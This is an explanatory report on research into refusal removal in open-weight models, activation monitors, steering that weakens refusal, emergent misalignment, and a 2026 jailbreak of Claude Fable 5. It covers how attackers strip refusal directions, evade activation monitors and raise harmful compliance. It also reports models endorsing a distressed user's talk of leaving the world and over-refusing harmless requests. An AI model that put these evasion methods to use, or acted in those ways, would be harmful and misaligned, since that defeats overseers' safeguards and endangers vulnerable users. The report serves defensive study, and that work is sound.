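Brugere and colleagues evaluated defences that compete with their own, running each at its published settings, which Truong had chosen for other models. When they searched for better settings for five of the defences, most improved, some by up to 0.32. They didn't test an attacker who repeats the search for directions on the defended model, and the decoy method came out too late for them to include. The ranking may therefore change. But two rival teams separately found that circuit breakers protected Llama models well and Qwen models hardly at all, so that result seems solid. In Muhamed and colleagues'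 tests, compliance after the basic attack was 1.1 per cent for a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers and 77.6 per cent for Qwen3. A developer therefore cannot assume that a defence that worked on someone else's model will work on a new one.

### Safety measures in pretraining

These defences all start from a finished model, but developers can also change the text that a model learns from. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes removing text that a classifier had rated unsafe, rewriting some of it as educational or cautionary material, tagging harmful passages, and adding examples of refusals. Removing the unsafe text was not enough by itself. Models kept more of their safety through later fine-tuning on harmless data when their training had also included the rewritten text and the refusals.

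The developers released a 1.7-billion-weight model for each stage of this recipe. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) used these models in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* to test which measures still work after refusal is removed. They took six of the models and four ordinary open ones, made a copy of each with refusal removed, and sent all 20 the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

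Of the six models, the one with all four measures resisted the attack best, refusing most harmful requests both before and after it. The model trained on filtered and rewritten text alone refused the largest number of harmful requests before the attack but complied with many of them afterwards, so a developer who tested the models only before the attack would have chosen it over the more resistant one. Adding either tags or refusals to the rewritten text made the model more resistant. Agnihotri and colleagues think this is because several kinds of training spread the safety signal more widely through the model.

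They also conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their evidence is thin, because none of the six models had refusal training as its only safety measure. The closest was the ordinary version of the same small model, which had no safety pretraining and lost many of its refusals.

A bigger problem is that Agnihotri and colleagues probably used a weak form of refusal removal, and their best pretraining recipe may have withstood it only for that reason. Among the ordinary models they attacked, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 14B lost none. Yet when Brugere and colleagues attacked the same Qwen3 model without a defence, it got the second-lowest score of their eight models. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, the basic attack raised compliance in a smaller Qwen3 model from 8.5 to 90.7 per cent. Agnihotri and colleagues' samples were also small. With 50 harmful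 requests, a refusal rate near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Still, this test is a good example of how defenders can use a published attack. The developers could design the pretraining recipe without knowing about the refusal direction, but nobody could have run the test without a known way to remove refusals.

### Detecting harm when the model complies

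As described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Before their work, researchers often assumed that the refusal direction represented harmfulness, and some used it to detect harmful requests. If that assumption were right, a jailbreak that weakened the refusal signal would also make the detector miss the harmful request.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two points, the end of the user's own words and the end of the whole input, just before the model starts its answer. Requests were grouped by whether they were harmful at the first point, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. A harmful request that the model was about to answer therefore sat among the harmful requests at the first point and among the harmless ones at the second.

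To check that the first grouping concerned harm, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking the model whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered no. When they steered it along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed to yes, and when they steered it along the refusal direction, the answer stayed no. The first result is strong evidence, because steering that only made the model more inclined to refuse probably would not have produced a yes. The second is weaker because, as a reader pointed out when the team presented the work online, "no" is an answer to the question and not a refusal. The team replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes the words a model uses to refuse. If so, steering along it might produce a "no" whether or not the model represents the request as harmful.

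Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector called Latent Guard, which takes a new request's activation at the first point and checks whether it lies closer to those of known harmful or known harmless requests. It doesn't use the model's answer, so it can flag a request that the model is about to fulfil. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, with the model Qwen2, it was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for the classifier Llama Guard 3. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harm signal for those instructions barely changed.

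Later work is less encouraging. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that internal detectors of this kind did no better than a much simpler one, which treats a request as harmful if the model refuses it. The comparison covered 15 models and held the false alarm rate equal, which is essential because a detector can catch every harmful request by flagging everything.

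A detector that catches only what the model already refuses adds no protection. Karne, whose 2026 work the same paper discusses, found that guard models and internal monitors flagged refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as answered ones, probably because blunt wording triggers both refusals and flags. Ball and colleagues found in 2026 that effective jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal as well as refusal. Zhao and colleagues had claimed only that some jailbreaks leave that signal intact, so the two results are compatible. The detector should help against jailbreaks that weaken refusal alone, but attackers have good reason to switch to those that also suppress the harmfulness signal.

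### Monitors in hosted models

Activation monitors are used mainly in hosted models, where outsiders cannot switch them off. They add little computation because they read activations the model already produces.

It matters that the monitor uses little compute because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are seriously harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. It would flag about 1,090 requests, of which about 1,000 would be harmless. An operator who blocked them all would annoy far more honest users than misusers, but could easily have a slower, more accurate system review them. Running that system on all million requests would take far more compute.

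*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research review, compares monitors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and describes them as a practical safeguard already deployed on leading models. Anthropic's monitor reads activations from all the model's layers, examines both the request and the answer, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's monitor reads a single middle layer, examines only the input, and covers cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from legitimate work. Anthropic got strong results when testers tried to break its system. Google DeepMind reported that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time with every method it tried. A monitor with that failure rate would give poor protection against a determined attacker who can send a thousand attempts, unless the operator notices and closes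 the account.

Operators can also keep attacking and repairing their own monitors. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outside testers it had paid to attack its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to match or beat everything those testers could find together, and in October it declared the goal met. The same cycle of attack and repair would work for any guard on a hosted model, whether or not the guard reads activations.

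In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team was giving more attention to monitoring. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text reveals less of what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

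That is a fairly modest claim for a company with a commercial interest in its safeguards, which makes it easier to believe. Unlike Latent Guard, many of the monitors Lindsey describes are meant to detect unwanted behaviour by the model itself, such as concealing a forbidden action, so a user's harmful request may never trigger them.

### What the defences owe to publication

The decoys, the disguise and the J.P. Morgan method could not exist without the published finding, because each works by spoiling the measurement that Arditi and colleagues described. But people learned the attack that these defences protect against from the same paper. At best, the defences leave a model about as safe as it would have been if nobody had known the attack. They are a real gain from publication only if attackers would soon have found the attack anyway, because defenders then benefited from learning about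 it at the same time.

Attackers used the finding much sooner than defenders did, within weeks of the April 2024 preview. The first defence designed around the refusal direction, a retraining method called ReFAT, appeared that September, while edits that need little computation took more than two years to appear. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, ReFAT cut compliance under the basic attack to 4.4 per cent, but compliance under the automated tool was still 85.3 per cent.

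Other defences drew little or nothing from the paper. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to stay safe while someone disturbs its activations, dates from March 2024, a month before the preview. RepBend, which did best against the automated tool, changes how a model represents harmful material in general and doesn't depend on locating one refusal direction. Researchers had been training probes on activations for years, so companies would probably have built activation monitors without the paper.

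The finding was more useful to defenders as a test and as an explanation. The published attack showed that some older defences, which had seemed effective, failed once someone altered the weights. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, for example, still had a compliance rate of 82.3 per cent under the automated tool, and the training also made it refuse most of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Zhao and colleagues found the separate harmfulness signal by asking what the refusal direction represented, which nobody could have asked before the direction was public.

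How well these defences protect a model depends on whether they work against attackers who know about them, and few of the teams tested this. When Muhamed and colleagues tested it, compliance rose to 65 per cent. Truong did not test it and lists more sophisticated attacks as an open question. Brugere and colleagues let attackers choose the best layer to attack, but not search for new directions on the defended model. For detectors, Bailey and colleagues have shown that an attacker can change a model's activations to evade a monitor while the model still behaves as the attacker wants. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* does not include such attacks, so its disappointing results come from easier conditions.

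Testing defences properly also creates dual-use knowledge. To simulate an informed attacker, Muhamed and colleagues had to design a stronger method of removing refusal, which they published with the defence. They argue that the method is a natural extension of public ones. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison could help an attacker choose a target, but think it would be worse to leave developers relying on defences that do not work. That seems right, particularly as hardly anyone has deployed these defences yet, so the comparison puts almost no one at risk.

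There is no public sign that the developer of any major open-weight model has adopted any of these defences. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares several recent open models with their predecessors and reports that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder. It was also still cheap and effective on GLM-5.3. Developers may have good reasons to wait. The six main models in the decoy tests had between seven and nine billion weights, and the largest in the J.P. Morgan comparison had 14 billion, but the open models that cause most concern are many times bigger. A company that rewards its staff for benchmark scores also has little incentive to give up even one point for protection that a skilled attacker can get around.

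### Models already downloaded

None of these defences can help a model whose original weights are already public, because an attacker will use those instead of the protected version. Truong says this and recommends the disguise only to developers who have not yet released their model.

Muhamed and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that hosting sites and other distributors could add decoys to models before passing them on, because this is so quick. But most models on such sites are variations on a few well-known releases, and anyone who wants a version without refusals can start from the unprotected original. In their own tests, they assume that the attacker has no such copy. The suggestion makes sense for the much smaller group of variations that have valuable new abilities and that their makers have never posted elsewhere.

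A developer's only chance to add a defence to a new model is before release. A good defence may stop people who can only run a ready-made tool from removing the model's refusals, and the 2024 method helped those people most. The protection lasts until somebody with more skill removes the refusals, perhaps by training the model further, and posts the result for everyone to download. Nanda's argument that one capable person is enough therefore applies to defences as well as to attacks. Delaying that removal by weeks or months could still be worthwhile for a very capable model, because it gives software companies time to fix the flaws that the model can find. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 would have been long enough to try a defence that takes minutes to apply, although nobody had shown that it works on a model of that size.

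## Steering models away from harm, and steering that weakens refusal

Developers can alter a model before release, read its activations to spot harm, or change those activations while the model runs, which is called activation steering. Arditi and colleagues used it to turn refusal on and off, but developers can also use it to make a model more cautious or to stop it drifting into harmful behaviour during a long conversation. Several groups found in 2025 and 2026 that steering for a harmless purpose, such as getting answers in a particular format, can accidentally weaken refusal.

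### Constant steering, conditional steering and limits

The simplest method adds the same amount along a direction to every activation. In the earlier three-number example, the developer raised one request's reading by 1.12, from 0.09 to well past 0.67, the midpoint between harmless and harmful requests. The same change would move the average harmless request from −0.45 to the midpoint. If the model refused everything above that point, it would refuse about half of all harmless requests.

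In 2025 Lee and colleagues proposed conditional steering to avoid this. Their system first checks whether the activation resembles those of the requests it is meant to catch, and adds the refusal direction only if it does. Most users then notice no change, but the safeguard works only as well as the detector. If the request in the example was harmful but innocently worded, a detector with its threshold at the midpoint would have missed it, and the system would not have steered the model.

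A developer can also set a limit and correct only the activations that cross it. If readings along some direction should stay at 4 or above, the system leaves a reading of 6 unchanged and raises a reading of 1 to 4. The developer doesn't need a detector for harmful requests but has to know which readings are normal.

All of these methods suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the steering out.

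### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in work done partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. To find one, the researchers gave another model a written description of the trait and had it write instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They then compared the average activations for answers that showed the trait with those for answers that didn't.

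Steering against a trait's persona vector reduced that trait in two open models of seven and eight billion weights, but strong steering also lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. Chen and colleagues got a better trade-off by steering a model towards the bad trait while fine-tuning it on data that would normally make it malicious or dishonest. They stopped steering once training was over. Because the steering already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less in that direction, and the finished model showed less of the trait with little loss of general knowledge.

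Developers can also use persona vectors to detect that fine-tuning has changed a model's character. This may be more useful to them than steering, since they can detect the change before anyone has talked to the new model.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied a model's character as a whole. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and demon. They subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average when the model answered as itself, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie towards one end, and roles such as bard and ghost towards the other.

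A model's position on the axis partly predicts whether it will comply with a harmful request. The researchers opened 2,750 conversations in various roles, followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, and compared the model's position after the opening with the share of harmful answers. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Much of the rest depended on which role the model was playing. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

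Lu and colleagues then used a method they call activation capping to keep two of the models near the Assistant end. It raises any reading below a limit to that limit and leaves other readings unchanged. They set the limit at the 25th percentile of readings from a sample of 912,000 answers. They had to apply it in several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 jailbreak attempts that asked the model to play a character. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. The researchers seem to have chosen the layers and the limit using the same measurements they report, so the effect might be somewhat smaller on new requests. Capping also left about two in five of the harmful answers, which is too many for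 a safeguard that has to work alone.

Capping also helped in conversations where the user wasn't trying to misuse the model. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had awakened a conscious machine, but responded more cautiously with capping. A refusal direction would probably help little here, because these users never made a harmful request that the model could refuse. The evidence is only a few conversations with simulated users, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped answers were the best way to treat someone at risk.

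The main difficulty is deciding what counts as normal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tested the published limits for Qwen 3 32B and found that limits set with English text do not transfer to other languages. If normal answers in another language have readings below the English limit, capping will alter them needlessly. If their readings are far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect. A company with users in 50 languages would therefore have to measure the normal range many times. Lu and colleagues also did not test the largest commercial models or models that reason at length before answering, which are the models most people use.

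### Steering with single neurons

Directions like these come from averages over many examples. The model also has many ready-made directions in its neurons, the small units inside each layer. Each neuron computes a number from its input, multiplies its fixed direction by that number and adds the result to the activation. In effect, it steers the model a little whenever the context triggers it.

Researchers had mostly stopped trying to interpret models through individual neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron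 added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published in November 2026, tested whether neurons are useful for safety. The neurons were chosen by reading what activates them and what they add to the model's computation, which requires no labelled examples or training. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. For detection, they generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

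Choosing which neurons to steer by reading their descriptions skips the training, so this approach should suit a developer who needs to deal with a new kind of harm before anyone has collected examples of it. It also makes steering easier for everyone else with access to the weights, including people who want more of the harmful behaviour, because they can find the same neurons just as easily.

### Harmless aims, weaker refusals

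Developers also steer models for purposes unrelated to harm, such as reducing needless refusals or getting answers in JSON, a standard format that other programs can read. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of steering on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They derived the steering directions from harmless examples only and kept the steering on for every request, as a developer might in a finished product.

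The steering had its intended effects. The share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61–69 per cent to 69–81 per cent. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18 to 1 per cent. The two Llama models rarely refused such requests even before steering, so their rates had little room to fall.

But all three models also became more willing to help with harmful requests. On the 400 requests in HarmBench, with no jailbreak, steering Llama 3 to refuse less raised its compliance rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent. JSON steering raised Llama 2's rate from 0 to 11.5 per cent, which is more surprising because a file format has no obvious connection with refusal. Both increases are too large to be due to chance. The classifier used to count these answers tended to miss harmful ones in Wan and colleagues' comparison, so the true rates could be higher.

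Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated method succeeded on 77 per cent of requests against the unsteered Llama 2, about 89 per cent with JSON steering and 95 per cent with steering to refuse less. Two other methods also did better against the steered model, but Xiong and colleagues tried these on only 50 requests. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent in that sample means five more successes, which could easily be chance.

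Xiong and colleagues think steering weakens refusal by changing the first few words of a response. Safety training mostly teaches a model to open with something like "I'm sorry", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. A model that starts with the opening bracket of a JSON file has skipped the apology, and it tends to continue as it began. To test this, they compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models assigned to each successive token of a harmful answer. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and quickly levelled off, as their explanation predicts.

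They also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60 per cent of harmful requests moved to the harmless side under either kind of steering. This is weaker evidence, because such maps distort distances. Steering to refuse less also did much more damage than JSON steering, though it moved almost the same share of requests, so the map must miss something that matters.

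Xiong and colleagues took their method for finding the refuse-less direction from Lee and colleagues' work on conditional steering, but applied the steering unconditionally. They did not test the obvious precaution of switching the steering off whenever a detector flags a harmful request. This would probably prevent much of the increase in compliance with blunt requests, but less of the increase with jailbreaks designed to get past detectors.

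### Overlap with the refusal direction

A month later, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, offered a way to predict which steering would weaken refusal. They steered six models, with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, towards traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness. They tested each model on harmful requests from a public collection, as written and with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the compliance rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually less than 15 points.

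The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards flattery generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems, or towards opposition to gay and transgender rights, made them more resistant to jailbreaks.

Similarity to the refusal direction predicted compliance much better. Vectors raised compliance when they pointed partly away from refusal and lowered it when they pointed partly towards it. Under one simple jailbreak, this similarity explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B. This jailbreak showed the relationship most clearly, so 85 per cent is probably near the most a developer could expect elsewhere.

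The relationship was also steeper in larger Qwen models. Changing a vector's similarity to the refusal direction from 0 (a right angle) to −0.1 (slightly away from refusal) was associated with an additional rise in compliance per unit of steering strength of about 19 percentage points in the 32-billion-weight Qwen and about 12.5 points in the seven-billion-weight version. If the trend continues, small overlaps that have little effect in a test model could have a large effect in a model used by the public.

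Li and colleagues then removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, and the effect on compliance shrank. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the overlap causes at least part of the effect.

Overlap can't be the whole cause, however. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov and colleagues found that even steering models along random directions could make them comply with harmful requests. So could steering along directions for ordinary concepts, which they identified with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into simpler features. A random direction has almost no overlap with the refusal direction. An activation in Qwen 7B has 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.017, positive or negative. By Li and colleagues' figures, that would change the compliance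 rate by about two points per unit of steering strength. Pushing activations far enough in any direction may therefore disrupt refusal, perhaps because safety training never covered such activations.

The two explanations call for different precautions. If steering weakens refusal only because the steering vector overlaps with the refusal direction, a developer can check for this in seconds by measuring the angle between them. If the strength of the steering also matters, a vector can pass that check and still weaken refusal, and the developer can find this out only by testing the steered model.

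### Steering and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as programming answers with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers have known about this effect since 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues asked whether steering alone can do the same in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They took a direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure programming answers and used it to steer the original model, Qwen3.5 27B.

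The original model gave almost no harmful answers. Steering raised the rate of harmful answers in all 16 categories of harm tested, including malware, economic harm and political campaigning. Steering with directions from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports also raised the rate. Overall, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model, and its answers strayed less into irrelevant talk about programming.

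The effect varied a lot with the size of the model and the layer that Cao and colleagues steered. Beyond a certain steering strength, harmful answers became less common because the output was no longer coherent. Korznikov and colleagues had found that their steering carried over only weakly from one subject to another, so whether narrow steering causes broad harm seems to depend on how researchers find the steering direction.

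"Misalignment" may also be too broad for what the main tests measured. Both collections consist of harmful requests, so a higher score means the model complied more often. The original work on emergent misalignment was striking because models volunteered malicious advice in reply to innocent questions. Cao and colleagues' main result could instead come from the same weakening of refusal that Xiong and Li found with milder steering. To distinguish weakened refusal from broader misalignment, someone would have to steer the model and then ask it innocent questions.

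Their experiment also has a different starting point from the other two. A developer could easily steer for JSON without suspecting anything, but nobody takes a direction from a model trained on insecure code to improve a product. An honest developer might still use one unknowingly, because, as Cao and colleagues point out, people could store steering vectors in shared collections and reuse them without knowing what training they came from.

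### Reducing the cost

By August 2026, two members of the March team had responded to the warnings, including their own. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) argue that most of the damage comes from a part of the steering vector that contributes little to the vector's intended effect. In March, Li and colleagues had tried to remove this part by assuming that it lay along the refusal direction. The August method instead searches for the single direction whose removal best restores refusal of harmful requests, while requiring that the steering keep its intended effect and that the model not refuse more harmless requests.

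Li and Kasneci tested this on three models and three traits: self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction). They sent harmful requests as written and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives percentage compliance rates, averaged over the traits and these seven kinds of test, with the worst combination of trait and test in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal direction removed | Steered, corrected |
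|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the known refusal direction helped only a little in two of the models. This fits Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that several directions control refusal, and it means the March explanation was incomplete. The learned correction did much better. With it, both Qwen models refused more harmful requests than they had before steering, and Llama nearly returned to its original refusal rate.

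The correction had only small side effects. In Qwen 7B and Llama, the corrected vectors changed the intended trait slightly more, on average, than the originals did. In Qwen 14B, they kept about 88 per cent of the original effect. On harmless requests that sound harmful, they raised the refusal rate by at most about four percentage points compared with the originals. The correction also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci had not used when searching for it, so it doesn't seem to be limited to particular attacks.

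"Separable" slightly overstates the result, though. When Li and Kasneci dropped the requirement about harmless requests for one trait in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 13 points. When they dropped both requirements, refusals rose by 50 points and the steering stopped having its intended effect. The harmful part of the vector can be removed without side effects only if the search for it is constrained to preserve the model's other behavior. Removing two, four or eight directions instead of one was no better overall.

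The method has a more basic limit when applied to vectors meant to make a model refuse less, which did the most damage in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The useful and harmful parts of such a vector may be largely the same, whereas Li and Kasneci chose traits whose purpose has little to do with refusing. Xiong and colleagues instead included harmful requests among the examples used to derive the vector. In preliminary tests, this reduced the damage and kept the benefit on harmless requests. JSON steering should be easier to correct than steering to refuse less, but nobody seems to have tried the August method on either.

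### What control over a behaviour shows about safety

If adding a direction reduces a behaviour, subtracting it will often increase that behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that steering towards the Assistant end made models more helpful and less harmful, while steering away made them more likely to take on other characters. A persona vector for malice can likewise suppress malice or produce it. Publishing an effective way to reduce a harmful behaviour in an open-weight model therefore usually also shows readers how to increase it.

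This matters less for a hosted model, because users can't access the steering. But someone running a model on their own computer can misuse it by steering along the same Assistant Axis that a company uses as a safeguard in its product.

However, steering a model in opposite directions doesn't always have opposite effects on compliance. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, the two Qwen models mostly became more compliant when steered towards the three traits and less compliant when steered away from them, but Llama often became more compliant in both directions. Under one kind of jailbreak, strong steering towards the traits raised Llama's compliance rate by 30 points on average, and equally strong steering away from them raised it by 24. A developer who found that steering one way weakened refusal in this case could not have fixed the problem by steering the other way.

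*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a model do a different task at each of four strengths. He also built two vectors that each steered the model toward their own task, but toward an unrelated third task when added together. These results show that a direction can have different meanings at different strengths, and that two vectors that pass their safety tests separately could fail when a developer uses both. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary steering often behaves this way.

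Success on one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Many safety researchers would like models to be more corrigible, for example. Li and Kasneci's original vector made Llama more corrigible, but it also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests by 18 percentage points. A test of corrigibility alone would have shown only the improvement. Corrigibility may itself explain the rise in compliance, because a model that gives way more readily to human correction could also give way more readily to human pressure. With the corrected vector, Llama was at least as corrigible and its compliance rose by less than two points, which suggests that greater corrigibility doesn't have to come with greater compliance with harmful requests.

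A model can comply with fewer harmful requests without becoming safer. In Li and colleagues' tests, steering towards opposition to gay and transgender rights lowered the compliance rate, so a developer who measured only jailbreaks would have mistakenly recorded a safer model. A model with a low compliance rate can also retain hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

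Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a change to a program's code. Developers would test the model for safety with and without steering, and test again whenever they change the vector, the layers or the strength. This is sensible and inexpensive compared with training a model, but deciding what to test is difficult. The researchers in these studies found side effects on refusal because they looked for them there, and Xiong and colleagues think steering could equally damage truthfulness, privacy or the model's estimates of its own certainty.

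### Why a warning differs from a new attack

Xiong and colleagues' paper and the 2024 paper on the refusal direction both show how to make a model more compliant. But their balance of benefit and risk is quite different, mainly because different people have to act on each finding for it to matter.

Xiong and colleagues assumed that the developer does the steering and that attackers can only send requests. Attackers who read the paper learn that some hosted models may be easier to jailbreak than they look. This changes their behavior very little, because they usually can't tell whether a hosted model is steered and would send the same jailbreaks either way. Developers learn to run a test they might otherwise have skipped, and if it shows that steering has made their model easier to jailbreak, they can switch the steering off for every user the same day.

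Someone with an open-weight model could apply the steering themselves, but basic refusal removal is already available and more effective. Steering raised Llama 3 8B's compliance rate to 38.5 per cent, whereas refusal removal raised it to 85 per cent in Muhamed and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different requests, so the exact gap isn't reliable, but a misuser has no reason to choose the weaker method. The added risk is close to zero as long as refusal removal remains easy.

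The paper could help a misuser in one situation, where an operator lets customers supply their own steering vectors. A customer could submit a vector derived from harmless data, and a check for harmful material would find nothing. Even then, the operator most needs the warning, because they would have to test the steered model rather than inspect the data.

A new way to raise compliance in open-weight models works even if the developer has made no mistake, and it helps defenders only if they can turn it into a safeguard for later models. Quick edits to protect the refusal signal appeared more than two years after the 2024 paper. Li and Kasneci's correction for steering came about six months after Xiong and colleagues' warning, and a developer could apply it to a steering vector already in use.

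It is harder to say how much defenders gained from the warning, because that depends on how many companies steer the models they sell, and little public information exists about this. Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude for a day in May 2024, but only as a demonstration. If hardly any companies steer their products, the warning has protected few people so far, but the risk is also smaller because there are few steered products to attack. Xiong and colleagues defend publication partly by arguing that developers may be running weakened models without knowing it, which is a good reason to publish even if only a handful of developers are doing so.

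The warning would probably have come out soon even without Xiong and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues had reported in 2025 that steering could break refusal, and Li and colleagues published their audit a month after Xiong and colleagues, so a delay by any one group would have achieved little.

Cao and colleagues' paper is closer to the 2024 case. They warn people who share and reuse steering vectors, but they also describe a way to get coherent harmful answers from an open-weight model, and the result doesn't depend on a developer's oversight. The marginal risk still looks small, because anyone who produces such a vector must first have a fine-tuned model that already gives harmful answers. The risk would be larger if someone released finished vectors, since people could then skip the fine-tuning.

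A paper can therefore contain both a warning and an attack, and its authors can often separate them. Developers need to know which kinds of steering weakened refusal, in which models and by how much, and how to test for it, but they don't need a vector tuned to weaken refusal as much as possible. The warning and the attack are harder to separate in Li and Kasneci's correction, because finding the harmful part of a vector also identifies a direction that weakens refusal. Someone who wants to misuse a model could in principle learn something from their published code. But refusal removal is easier and probably works better for that purpose, and developers need a way to find the direction in order to apply the correction.

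## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the reporting of flaws

A hosted model has one owner, who can fix a flaw for every user at once, so it makes sense to tell the owner first and the public later. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon privately told Anthropic about a jailbreak of its new model, Claude Fable 5. The US government soon heard about the jailbreak too, and three days after the model's launch the government imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to switch it off. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

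### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

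Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its researchers were testing Fable 5's safeguards that week. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the researchers found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

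Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before Anthropic made either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national.

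US export rules can count giving technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because the powers it relied on were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems used over the internet.

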